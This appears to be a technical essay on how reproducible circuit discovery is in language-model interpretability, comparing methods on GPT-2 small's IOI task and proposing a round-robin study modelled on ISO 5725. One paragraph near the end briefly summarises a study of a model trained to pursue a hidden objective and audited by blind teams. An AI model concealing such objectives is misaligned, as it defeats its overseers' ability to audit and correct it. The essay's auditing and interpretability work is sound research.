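Of the 272 transfers, 100 failed, and noise in the test prompts should account for only about seven of those failures. Noise may also explain some of the others, because that estimate does not cover the choice of prompts used to find the circuits. The 86 pairs that failed in only one direction are weak evidence of different mechanisms, since a circuit for a harder variant may contain what an easier one needs. For example, a circuit for adding three numbers can also work for two. Only the seven pairs that failed in both directions strongly suggest that the model uses different mechanisms for the same task.

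### What more prompts can fix

Using more prompts reduces sampling error, and with enough of them a circuit can be quite repeatable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* studied how models decide whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing, as in "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". It used EAP-IG on three samples of 500 prompt pairs, all with the same template. In each of four models, the circuits from different samples had Jaccard indices of 0.8 to 1.0. These circuits contained about 2% to 13% of the edges and recovered 85% of the full model's effect. When the expected answers changed from common nouns to names, the new circuits' overlap with the original ones fell to between 0.4 and 0.7.

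Using more prompts does not remove differences between methods. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also ran relevance patching (RelP), which, like LRPEAP, uses layer-wise relevance propagation. RelP was nearly as consistent across prompts as EAP-IG, with recurring components making up a median of 78.4% of each circuit. Yet the two methods' component circuits for the same task, each based on 1,000 prompts, had a Jaccard index of only 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Noise between prompts is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Feldhus and colleagues' results for Qwen on MNLI also suggest this, because PEAP agreed with itself across halves of the data much better than it agreed with LRPEAP.

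Adding prompts from the same template also does not help if the effect varies between templates. Suppose that an edge's effect has a standard deviation of 0.05 between prompts and 0.03 between templates. With 1,000 prompts from one template, the standard error of its average over all templates is 0.030, almost all of it due to the choice of template. With 100 prompts from each of ten templates, the standard error is 0.010.

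Using many templates gives a better estimate of the average effect, but the resulting circuit may combine several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* showed this by mixing prompts from two tasks, addition and entity binding. The circuits found separately for each task overlapped by only 0.26, and at 5% of the edges neither worked on the other task. A circuit found on an equal mixture recovered 90% of the full model's effect on addition and 85% on entity binding. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would make this circuit more repeatable, but it would still combine the two mechanisms.

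## The view that a model contains many equally good circuits

Some researchers argue that a trained network usually contains many circuits that do the same task equally well, so two methods can return different circuits and both be right. On this view, disagreement is not only noise, and giving a method more prompts would not necessarily lead to a single circuit.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

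Nobody can check every possible circuit in a language model, but researchers can do so in a network with a few neurons. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subgraph on its own, and 85 of them got every answer right.

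They then asked what each neuron in those circuits computes. A neuron could count as an AND gate, for example, if some cut-off split its activations into 0s and 1s that matched AND. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. They also tried starting from two logical formulas for XOR and using interchange interventions to search for neurons that carried the intermediate values. They found 159 perfect placements, with some for each formula.

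The number of circuit interpretations grows quickly with the size of the network. For networks trained on a single logic gate, the median rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

Some of these explanations hardly differ. One of the 85 circuits can contain another, because a working circuit plus a harmless connection counts as a second working circuit. Interpretations can also overlap. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations for one circuit in another XOR network, but these use only six different sets of cut-offs and otherwise vary only in the names of the gates. For example, one neuron can be called either OR or "copy the first input", because those gates differ only when the first input is 0 and the second is 1, which never happens in that circuit. Even so, six sets of cut-offs remain, and Méloux and colleagues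 report that preferring the sparsest circuits did not single out one explanation either.

The implications for large models are less clear. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, so spare capacity probably accounts for part of the effect. A language model uses the same weights for many tasks and may have less spare capacity for each. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last three layers. But those layers contain only 21 of the network's roughly 117,000 connections, so the result doesn't show that circuits for the whole network can differ much.

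### Searching for different circuits in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues looked for different circuits on purpose. Their method learns a mask over the edges, as edge pruning does, but sets the removed edges to zero, so the circuit has to work without any help from the rest of the model. Training minimises

task error + λₛ × size + λ꜀ × incompleteness + λₒ × overlap,

where the λs are weights. Incompleteness is high if the model can still do the task without the circuit. The overlap term applies once earlier runs have found a set of edges R:

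overlap = (sum of σ(lₑ) over the edges e in R) / (number of edges in the model).

Here lₑ is the adjustable score of edge e, and σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 if the edge is likely to stay. Each new run is therefore penalized for every old edge it reuses.

This produced the two perfectly accurate IOI circuits that overlap by 4.1%. On eight other sets of prompts, mostly about grammar, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate. Without the penalty, pairs from different random seeds overlapped by 18.5% on IOI and by 20% to 26% on the other sets.

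Chen and colleagues then ran the IOI search twenty times with the penalty and twenty times without it.

| Twenty IOI circuits | No penalty | Penalty on reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of edges | 987 | 929 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 |
| Edges in all twenty circuits | 20 | 11 |
| Edges in all twenty, as a share of those in at least one | 0.30% | 0.15% |

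They conclude that the runs were not converging on a common core, and that a discovered circuit is one of many valid implementations of the task.

### The same test on ACDC, EAP and edge pruning

Chen and colleagues repeated IOI searches with three other methods to show that this was not specific to their own. For ACDC, they changed only the arbitrary order in which it tests the attention heads within a layer. For edge pruning, they changed the random seed.

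| Method and setting | Average edges | Edges in every run | Edges in at least one run | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, values from corrupted prompts | 353 | 174 | 608 | 91% |
| ACDC, zeros | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 88% |
| Edge pruning, KL divergence | 499 | 226 | 787 | 97% |
| Edge pruning, task error | 320 | 35 | 644 | 99% |

The number of equally good circuits depends heavily on how circuits are scored. With the KL divergence, which requires a circuit to match the full model's probabilities for every word, 45% of an average edge-pruning circuit appeared in every run. With task error, which requires only that the circuit prefer the right name, the figure was 11%. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the KL divergence makes edge pruning look more stable than it is. But the weaker requirement, which their own search uses, may instead admit circuits that get the right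 answer in ways the full model does not.

EAP has no random element, so the variation came from changing the names in the prompts. The resulting circuits overlapped less as EAP kept more edges, although chance alone would make larger circuits overlap more. But EAP's circuits did the task poorly, so they are weak evidence that a model contains many *good* circuits.

### The idea behind the existence proof

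Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's output, an edge that adds 0.5 to the logit difference could be replaced by two that add 0.3 and 0.2. Thousands of edges allow so many combinations that some should add up to almost the same total.

The proof uses the pigeonhole principle. It divides the range of possible outputs into small cells. If there are more circuits of a given size than cells, at least two must have outputs in the same cell, so their outputs are nearly identical. A stronger version of the counting condition guarantees that two circuits with outputs in the same cell share few edges. If the model's answer scores far enough above the alternatives, a small difference in output does not change the answer.

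The counting condition is hard to meet because each added prompt multiplies the number of cells. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge per attention head or MLP, which gives 156 edges for GPT-2 small and at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of any one size. With only two cells per prompt, 153 prompts produce more cells than that, so the proof no longer guarantees that low-overlap pairs exist, though they may.

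The proof also shows only that two circuits match each other. The theorem assumes that they match the full model, and two circuits could agree by being wrong in the same way. The experiments are therefore much better evidence than the proof.

### Whether the twenty circuits share a core

The figures of 0.15% and 0.30% cannot show that the circuits have no common core. Each additional run can only shrink the set of edges found in all circuits and enlarge the set found in at least one, so the ratio of the first set to the second would become small even if every circuit contained the same essential edges.

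A comparison with chance is more informative. If twenty circuits each contained a random 3% of the model's edges, the expected number of edges in all twenty would be

32,491 × 0.03²⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁶.

Even if the circuits drew only from the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one of them, the expected number of edges common to all of them would be about 2 × 10⁻¹³. The observed numbers are 20 without the penalty and 11 with it. With the penalty, the common set shrank to 11 edges at the sixteenth run and stayed there for the remaining four, even though each of those runs was penalized for reusing them.

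With everything except those 11 edges set to zero, the model still chooses the right name more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues searched within the 11 edges for the smallest circuit that still worked and found a chain of three. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to an attention head in layer 10, then to the output. This chain alone is 86.7% accurate. Removing its edges from the circuits found with the penalty cut their average accuracy to 52.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. When the search was not allowed to use the three edges, it found no circuit with accuracy above 80%.

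Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that none of the three is indispensable, because the full model works without any one of them.

| Core edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The table supports that statement about single edges, but it also shows that the core matters. Similarly, removing one input of an OR can leave its output unchanged even though the inputs matter.

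The pattern is also strange for a chain, since cutting one edge already interrupts the chain and a second cut should make little further difference. The 31% figure is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model tends to choose the wrong name. Setting the edges to zero may disrupt other computations as well as remove information.

Their main reply is that the core looks essential only because IOI combines two kinds of prompt. In one, the correct name comes first ("Mary and John … John gave a drink to"), and in the other it comes second ("John and Mary … John gave a drink to"). When they searched on each kind separately and excluded all three core edges, they still found what they describe as highly functional circuits, containing less than 3.5% of the model's edges.

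This reply is weaker than it looks, because splitting the prompts makes the task easier. If the right name always comes first, a circuit can succeed by copying the first name, without detecting which name is repeated. Running each circuit on the other kind of prompt would test this, since a circuit that relies on position should almost always output the wrong name. Without that test, we can't rule out that the core is dispensable only for tasks that don't require the model to detect the repetition.

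### Different circuits that seem to do the same thing

Bayat Makou and colleagues accept that discovery methods return many circuits but draw a different conclusion. They looked for circuits that continue a repeated sequence in five models. In each model they ran three searches for each of four levels of word frequency and three for a mixture of all four, which gave 75 circuits. In every model, circuits for the same frequency overlapped slightly more than circuits for different frequencies, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index. The difference is statistically reliable, and a researcher could easily take it to mean that the model handles rare and common words differently.

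They think it does not, and call the pattern "phantom specialization". Much of their evidence comes from sorting edges by how many of the five conditions each appears in. The edges found in all five form a strict core, which on its own reached 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. The edges found in at least three conditions did far better, and in the four models above 70 million parameters they closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuits.

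This result suggests that requiring an edge to appear in every circuit is the wrong way to look for a core. If two edges can replace each other, each search may keep only one of them, so neither would appear in every circuit. A majority rule is less strict. It would count the edges found in at least eleven of the twenty IOI circuits, and there could be many more than 11 or 20 such edges.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also added edges specific to one frequency to the strict core. These edges improved accuracy on other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as on their own frequency. The researchers describe the edges as found in only one condition, but the improvement equals the whole accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit in all five models. This suggests the test compares complete circuits, so it is better evidence that circuits transfer between frequencies than that the rarest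 edges are generic.

Repeated searches also suggest that a model contains many equally good circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three searches at the same frequency. Yet across the five models, circuits were on average 99% to 102% as accurate on the data from another search as on their own. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples, but this is less informative because circuits with 88% to 96% accuracy, like these, would match on 79% to 92% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated.

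They repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, using another 75 circuits. The edges found in at least three of five conditions again recovered nearly all the accuracy, this time in all five models.

### A check on two known mechanisms

To check that their test can detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case where it should. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it. After the other, it must ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different correct answers.

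Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of them, switching off the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and switching off the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. The researchers then ran the same circuit search and comparisons on those six.

| Comparison | Jaccard index | Accuracy on the other data |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated searches, same rule | 0.79 | about 100% |
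| Different rules | 0.21 (0.14 expected from size) | 58% |

The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, and its failure to find them for rare and common words is some evidence that the model does not use separate mechanisms for those words.

However, the two rules require different answers, so a circuit that copies from the prompt must fail when the right answer is in the table, whatever its edges are. The check shows that the transfer test can distinguish two functions, but not that it can distinguish two mechanisms for the same function, which is the question the IOI circuits raise. For example, repeated addition and long multiplication are different methods, but both would pass the same arithmetic tests.

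Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the full model by taking its internal state at the last position of one prompt and inserting it into a run on another prompt with words of a different frequency. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, as often as when the words had similar frequencies. But this worked best in the later layers, where the state probably already contains the answer, so two different routes to that answer could pass the test.

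### Whether different edges mean different mechanisms

Two circuits with different edges may still implement the same mechanism, because they can send the same information through different components. Bayat Makou and colleagues separate three possibilities: the search is unstable, several minimal circuits are equally valid, or the model contains several independent routes. They consider their results direct evidence for the first two but only consistent with the third.

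Chen and colleagues favour the third. They say their circuits are all active when the model runs normally, rather than serving as backups. If so, removing one circuit should leave the other working. Removing the first IOI circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model's accuracy falls to 46%. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the remaining edges interfere when the first circuit is missing. The training method also rewards circuits whose removal breaks the task, which may be one reason the same few edges recur across circuits. A cleaner test would remove only the 1,062 edges that the first circuit does not share with the second.

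A circuit can also do a task in a way the full model does not. Wang and colleagues found that the attention head in the three-edge chain works against the right answer in the full model. In the chain, the head receives no input that would direct its attention to particular words, so it presumably attends to all of them equally. If it lowers a name's logit each time the name occurs, it lowers "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. That would explain the chain's high accuracy, but the hand-found circuit works differently. It would be straightforward to check whether the head's output depends on how many times a name occurs.

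How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Likewise, someone who only wants to predict a model's answers can use any circuit that predicts them well. But an engineer who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know about every circuit that can produce it, because removing one may leave another intact.

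### Reporting a set of circuits

If a task has many valid circuits, a comparison study should treat the set of them as the measurand. Comparing one circuit from each method is then not enough. Suppose a model has exactly two valid circuits, one with edges a, b and c and the other with edges a, d and e. If two methods each find a different one, their results have a Jaccard index of 0.2.

| How the methods behave | Average overlap, two runs of one method | Average overlap, one run of each method |
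|---|---|---|
| Both return either circuit at random | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Each always returns a different one | 1.0 | 0.2 |

In the top row, the methods agree completely about the set, although a single comparison between them gives 0.2 half the time. In the bottom row, each method looks perfectly repeatable but has found only half of the answer. A deterministic method such as EAP will tend to produce results like those in the bottom row unless researchers vary the prompts between runs.

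Besides the figures that any comparison of two circuits should include, a study of this kind would need to report:

- The rule for membership of the set, including the type of ablation, the performance measure, the lowest acceptable score and the largest acceptable size. The edge-pruning results show how much the set can change with the measure.
- Several circuits from each method. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more.
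- The share of circuits that contain each edge, and how well the edges found in more than half of them perform alone. In the invented example, a has a share of 100% and the other edges 50% if the methods choose at random.
- The lowest overlap between two acceptable circuits that a deliberate search can find, for example with a penalty on reuse.
- What happens to the full model when researchers remove the common edges one at a time and in groups.

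The shares depend on the search as well as the model. The penalty on reuse reduced the number of edges found in all twenty IOI circuits from 20 to 11 in the same model. Two methods can also explore the same set of circuits unevenly, so a difference in their shares does not by itself show that they disagree about which circuits are valid.

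## How a round-robin study would separate the sources of disagreement

Two published circuits can differ because of the prompts, the settings, the research team, the method or the model, and most comparisons change several of these at once. A round robin would vary them separately and measure how much each contributes to the disagreement. Laboratories have a standard design for the simplest case, in which several teams use one method. Extending that design to circuits and to several methods is a proposal.

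### Several teams, one method

The standard is ISO 5725-2, from the International Organization for Standardization. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2021) reproduces its 2019 edition in full. The current edition, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), mainly corrects typos and updates references.

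In this design, p laboratories each measure the same object n times. The model for a single result y is

y = m + B + e,

where m is the general mean, B is the laboratory's own bias and e is the random error of one measurement. B is the same for every result from a given laboratory, while e changes each time. A research team with a bug or an unusual default setting would have a B of its own.

Let sᵢ be the standard deviation of team i's results, ȳᵢ their average, and ȳ the average over all teams. When every team has the same number of results, the estimates are

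repeatability variance = (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₚ²)/p,

between-team variance = Σ(ȳᵢ − ȳ)²/(p − 1) − repeatability variance/n,

reproducibility variance = between-team variance + repeatability variance.

The second formula subtracts a term because each team's average contains some random error, so the averages would differ slightly even if all the teams were equivalent. If the result is negative, the standard sets it to zero.

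Suppose, with invented numbers, that five teams each run the same discovery method three times, with fresh prompts each time, and measure the faithfulness of the circuit found in each run. The teams' averages are 0.82, 0.78, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.80, and the standard deviation across each team's runs is 0.02.

1. The repeatability variance is 0.02² = 0.0004.
2. The overall average is 0.79, and the variance of the five team averages is 0.0128/4 = 0.0032.
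3. The between-team variance is 0.0032 − 0.0004/3 = 0.00307.
4. The reproducibility variance is 0.00307 + 0.0004 = 0.00347, so the reproducibility standard deviation is 0.059.

Reproducibility is therefore about three times repeatability, and differences between teams account for 88% of the variance. If the errors are roughly normal, two runs should differ by less than 0.06 in 95% of cases when the same team does both, and by less than 0.16 when different teams do them. If one team's paper reports 0.85 for a new method and another team's paper reports 0.75 for an old one, the difference of 0.10 does not show that the new method is better.

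The team with 0.70 has a large influence on this result. Without it, the reproducibility standard deviation would be 0.034. The standard checks for outliers with Grubbs' test, which divides the team's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the team averages. Here that is 0.09/0.057 = 1.59. With five teams, a value must exceed 1.715 to even count as suspicious, so the team stays in.

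Chemists also find large differences between laboratories, even with a standardised method. In one of the standard's worked examples, eight laboratories measured the sulfur in coal samples. For the sample with the least sulfur, about 0.69% by mass, the repeatability standard deviation was 0.015 percentage points and the reproducibility standard deviation was 0.026, so differences between laboratories accounted for about two-thirds of the reproducibility variance.

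Five teams are too few to estimate the reproducibility standard deviation precisely. For three runs per team, the standard gives planning figures for how far the estimate may fall from the true value, at a 95% probability.

| Teams | If reproducibility is twice repeatability | If it is five times repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±58% | ±67% |
| 10 | ±39% | ±45% |
| 20 | ±27% | ±31% |
| 40 | ±19% | ±22% |

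For a ratio of three, the formula behind the table gives ±64% with five teams. If the true value were 0.059, a study of that size could easily report anything from 0.02 to 0.10. More runs per team would hardly help. With five teams and a ratio of five, going from two runs to four narrows the range from ±68% to ±67%.

Recruiting ten or twenty teams may be easier than it sounds, because the standard defines a laboratory as a combination of operator, equipment and test site. One organisation can count as several laboratories if it has several operators with independent equipment. In interpretability, the equipment is mostly code, so two people in one group could count as two teams if each wrote their own implementation. Two universities that run the same public software library would share their equipment, and any bug in the library would shift the general mean instead of adding to the between-team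 variance.

### From scores to edges

The standard covers only methods that give a single value on a continuous scale, such as a faithfulness score, so it doesn't cover methods that give a circuit. To apply the formulas to circuits, researchers can code each edge as 1 if a circuit contains it and 0 if it doesn't, compute the variances for each edge, and add them up over all edges.

The sums have a simple meaning. The variance of any set of numbers, with the usual divisor of one less than their count, equals half the average squared difference between pairs. For numbers that are all 0 or 1, the squared difference is 1 when two circuits disagree about the edge and 0 when they agree. Adding up over edges therefore gives

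total variance = ½ × average number of edges on which two circuits differ.

For example, three circuits might have the edges {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b}. The first and third are identical, and each differs from the second on two edges, b and c. The average number of differing edges over the three pairs is 4/3, and half of that is 2/3. The variances of the individual edges are 0 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/3 for c, which also add to 2/3.

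If every team contributes the same number of circuits, the formulas become

repeatability variance = ½ × average difference between two circuits from the same team,

reproducibility variance = ½ × average difference between two circuits from different teams,

and the between-team variance is the second minus the first. A study of this kind needs only a count of differing edges for each pair of circuits.

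ISO's *Statistical analysis for evaluating the precision of binary measurement methods* warns that the ISO 5725 series is not mathematically suitable for binary data, because its basic models assume normally distributed errors. The identity above is algebraic and holds for any numbers, but Grubbs' test and the planning figures rely on normality, so they do not apply to binary data. Edges also tend to enter or leave a circuit together, so treating them as thousands of independent measurements would make the results look far too precise. It is safer to estimate uncertainty by resampling whole teams and recomputing the variances each time.

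Differences in circuit size also count as variance. A 100-edge circuit inside a 1,000-edge one differs from it on 900 edges, so the study should fix the number of edges. It should also report the disagreement expected by chance. Two 500-edge circuits chosen uniformly at random from GPT-2 small's edges would differ on about 985 edges.

### Several methods in every team

The standard design has one method, so it cannot compare EAP-IG with ACDC. If every team runs every method, the model gains more terms:

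result = mean + method + team + combination of method and team + prompts + seed.

The combination term covers cases such as a team being good at edge pruning but bad at ACDC. "Seed" stands for any arbitrary choice within a method that can vary while the prompts stay the same, such as the order in which ACDC tests the edges.

To separate the terms, researchers compare pairs of circuits that differ in some respects but not others. Here are invented results for 500-edge circuits.

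| What differs between the two circuits | Differing edges | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 44 | 0.92 |
| Seed and prompts | 120 | 0.79 |
| Seed, prompts and team | 200 | 0.67 |
| Seed, prompts and method | 420 | 0.41 |
| Seed, prompts, team and method | 480 | 0.35 |

Half the figure in the last row, 240, is the total variance. The rest is subtraction.

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
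|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 44/2 | 22 | 9% |
| Prompts | (120 − 44)/2 | 38 | 16% |
| Team | (480 − 420)/2 | 30 | 12.5% |
| Method | (480 − 200)/2 | 140 | 58% |
| Combination of method and team | What remains | 10 | 4% |

The Jaccard indices would not allow this calculation, because they do not add up in the same way.

The variance for methods means something different from the variance for teams. In Guthrie's terms, the teams are a sample from a population, but the methods are a fixed set, because researchers don't choose EAP-IG, ACDC and edge pruning at random. The 58% therefore applies only to the methods in the study, and adding a close relative of EAP-IG would probably lower it. For this reason, researchers should also report the difference for each pair of methods.

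Each of the five views of disagreement leads to a different expectation about such a study.

| View | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Methods should be judged by what their circuits do | Faithfulness varies little between methods, even where the edges vary a lot |
| Disagreement is error | Methods differ even when they aim at the same quantity, and some come much closer than others to a built-in circuit |
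| Methods answer different questions | The method share falls sharply once all methods use the same prompt pairs, direction of patching and output measure |
| Disagreement is mostly noise | Prompts have a large share, which shrinks as the samples grow |
| A model contains many equally good circuits | A new seed changes many edges but leaves faithfulness the same |

The shares alone cannot distinguish all of these sources of disagreement. A large method share could result from error, from methods answering different questions, or from each method consistently returning a different one of several good circuits. The seed share may not reveal the last possibility, because EAP has no random element and would return the same circuit no matter how many others the model contained. The study therefore also needs a model with a known mechanism and a second round with matched questions.

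### A protocol

A study could use GPT-2 small and the IOI task, three methods and at least ten teams:

1. The organisers fix the model, the division into edges, the circuit size and the ablation for measuring faithfulness. They distribute the prompts and the weights as files with checksums.
2. They write out each method in full, including the output measure, the corrupted prompts and the rule for choosing edges.
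3. Teams practise on a separate model with a public answer, so that they can find gross errors in their code before the study begins.
4. Every team then receives three coded packages. Two contain GPT-2 small in disguise, with different samples of prompts. The third contains a small model with a built-in circuit.
5. Every team runs each method on each package with two seeds. With ten teams, this gives 10 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 circuits.
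6. Teams send their circuits, unrounded edge scores and code to the organisers, who open nothing until everyone has finished.
7. In a second round, the same teams repeat the work with one part of the instructions changed.

The first two packages are blind duplicates. The standard requires repeated measurements to be independent, as if each were on a different material. If operators might let earlier results influence later ones, organisers should consider sending coded samples, so that nobody knows which ones match. In interpretability, a researcher who gets two very different circuits for the same model will probably look for a bug, but probably won't if the circuits are similar, so the reported repeatability will look better than it is.

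The organisers can easily disguise GPT-2 small from a casual reader by shuffling the twelve heads in each layer. The order of the heads is arbitrary, so shuffling doesn't change what the model computes, and the organisers can convert the head numbers in the reported circuits back afterwards. This would prevent teams from steering their results towards the heads that Wang and colleagues found by hand. A determined team could still identify the model from its weights, so the instructions would have to forbid that.

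The X-ray comparison by Wählisch and colleagues suggests that results can agree more closely when participants know the answer. Results for the cobalt film, whose value the participants already knew, had a spread of about 3%, compared with about 6% for the other single-metal films. Wählisch and colleagues think some laboratories may have calibrated their instruments with the published value. That is legitimate in a chemical study, but in a study of agreement it would make independent results look closer than they are. The built-in circuit in the third package should therefore be new, since the answers for existing benchmark models are public.

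The third package is needed to catch errors that all the teams share, such as wrong edges that every team gets from EAP. How well results from the built model apply to ordinary models depends on whether it is commutable with them, that is, whether the methods behave the same way on both.

The standard also recommends operators who routinely make such measurements. For a discovery method, this means users rather than its inventors, who may know tricks that the written instructions leave out. If an inventor's team takes part, the organisers could analyse its results separately. A large gap between the inventors' and users' results would show that the written method is incomplete.

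The standard also supports the requirement for unrounded scores. If a method does not specify the number of digits, rounding should be no coarser than half the repeatability standard deviation. If that standard deviation were 0.02, results would need steps of 0.01 or finer. Published CMD scores for the best circuit methods are often 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03, so one rounding step can decide which method ranks first.

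The second round would measure how much the settings matter. In the first round, half the teams could receive only a short description, such as "EAP-IG with five steps, 500 edges", and the other half the full instructions. In the second round, both groups would get the full instructions. If the between-team variance fell from 70 to 30 in the first group and stayed the same in the other, then 40 of the original 70 came from settings that the short description left open. If the variance also fell in the other group, that fall would show how much was due to practice. The organisers could test the effect of matched questions in the same way, by letting each method use its usual ablation and output measure in one round and requiring the same ones for all methods in the next.

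The differences that remain are much easier to explain in interpretability than in laboratory measurement. Wählisch and colleagues concluded that they could not isolate the exact causes of the deviations between laboratories, partly because details of the instruments are proprietary. In interpretability, the organisers can test code one part at a time. If two teams using EAP-IG differ on 200 edges, the organisers can run one team's program with the other's prompt handling, then with the other's gradient code, and so on until the difference disappears.

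### Plotting pairs of results

A Youden plot, named after the statistician W. J. Youden, quickly shows how much of the variation comes from teams. Each laboratory measures two similar samples and appears as one point, with its result for one sample on the horizontal axis and for the other on the vertical axis. Lines at each sample's average result (the median in Youden's version) divide the plot into four quarters.

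If the variation is purely random, a laboratory that reads high on one sample is no more likely to read high on the other, so the points form a round cloud. If laboratories have their own biases, those that read high on one sample also read high on the other, and the points stretch along the diagonal from lower left to upper right. A point's position along the diagonal mostly reflects the laboratory's bias, and its distance from the diagonal reflects random error.

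Here are invented faithfulness scores for five teams on two samples of prompts. Each team's average is the same as in the earlier example.

| Team | Sample A | Sample B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.81 | +0.02 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.80 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.84 | +0.02 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.69 | +0.02 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.81 | −0.02 |

Both samples average 0.79. Teams 1 and 3 fall in the upper right quarter and team 4 far into the lower left, so the points follow the diagonal, with a correlation of 0.88. Half the variance of the differences between the two samples is 0.0004, and its square root gives a repeatability of 0.02. The covariance between the samples is 0.0030, which estimates the between-team variance and is close to the earlier figure of 0.00307.

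A single pair of samples can be misleading, as the X-ray results show. Two of the nine laboratories read above average on all four samples containing chromium, cobalt and copper, so they would appear in the upper right of a Youden plot for any two of those samples. A third laboratory read high on the two samples with separate layers of metal and low on the two alloys. It would appear in the upper right on a plot of the layered samples, in the lower left on a plot of the alloys, and well off the diagonal on a plot with one of each. No laboratory read consistently high or low across the whole study.

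Interpretability teams may behave in the same way. A team's code might handle IOI prompts correctly but misalign the tokens in another task, where the names or numbers have different lengths. This team would look normal on a plot of two IOI samples, so organisers should plot pairs of tasks as well as pairs of samples. For circuits, each axis needs a single number, such as faithfulness or the share of a built-in circuit's edges that the team recovered.

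### Studies that come close

Even reproduction and replication studies are uncommon in explainable AI, as the computer scientist Nava Tintarev observed at a seminar described in *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025).

The best-known study with many teams, *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams* (2020), comes from brain imaging. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans and the same nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. On five of the hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of the teams reported a positive result. Some teams that reached opposite conclusions had produced very similar maps of brain activity before they applied their thresholds. The same could easily happen with circuits, so the protocol above requires edge scores as well as the final edges.

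That study measured the combined spread across teams and analyses. Because each team used its own analysis, the study could not fully separate the effect of the team from that of its analysis.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model. Three teams found it. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data, so its failure may be due more to limited access than to lack of skill. The design resembles the third package in the protocol, but the teams could use any technique, and the outcome was whether they found the objective, not how far their measurements agreed.

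The nearest precursor for circuits is the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a contest built on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. It already meets several of the requirements, since all participants worked with the same models and tasks, and Arad and colleagues scored every circuit on a private test set with the same ablation. Two of the organisers also co-wrote one of the entries, but this is not unusual in metrology. Germany's PTB, for example, helped organise the X-ray comparison and took part in it.

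However, the contest lacks the most important feature of a round robin, because no two teams ran the same method. Three teams entered eight circuit methods, and each team ran only its own. In the model above, every score therefore contains both a method effect and a team effect, and no analysis can separate them.

One entry in the contest scores whole paths through the network instead of single edges. On the IOI task, it had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small, equal to the best score in the contest. In Qwen-2.5 its CMD was 0.57, while the other entries scored 0.01 or 0.02 and random scores got 0.72. The method may not suit Qwen, or the team's code may have a fault that affects only that model. If a second team had run the same method, its score would have been strong evidence for one of these explanations.

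There is some direct evidence of a team effect. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, describe the entry from one of the three teams and report that they could not precisely reproduce the benchmark's own baseline scores, so they advise readers to treat their scores on the public test set with caution. They do not give the size of the discrepancy, which a round robin would measure.

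The published tables also conflict on one baseline, the version of EAP-IG that blends embeddings. Arad and colleagues' table is for the private test set, but its figures for this baseline are the ones Mondorf and colleagues list for the public test set.

| CMD (lower is better) | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, according to Arad and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
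| Baseline, according to Mondorf and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mondorf and colleagues' best entry, a combination of methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

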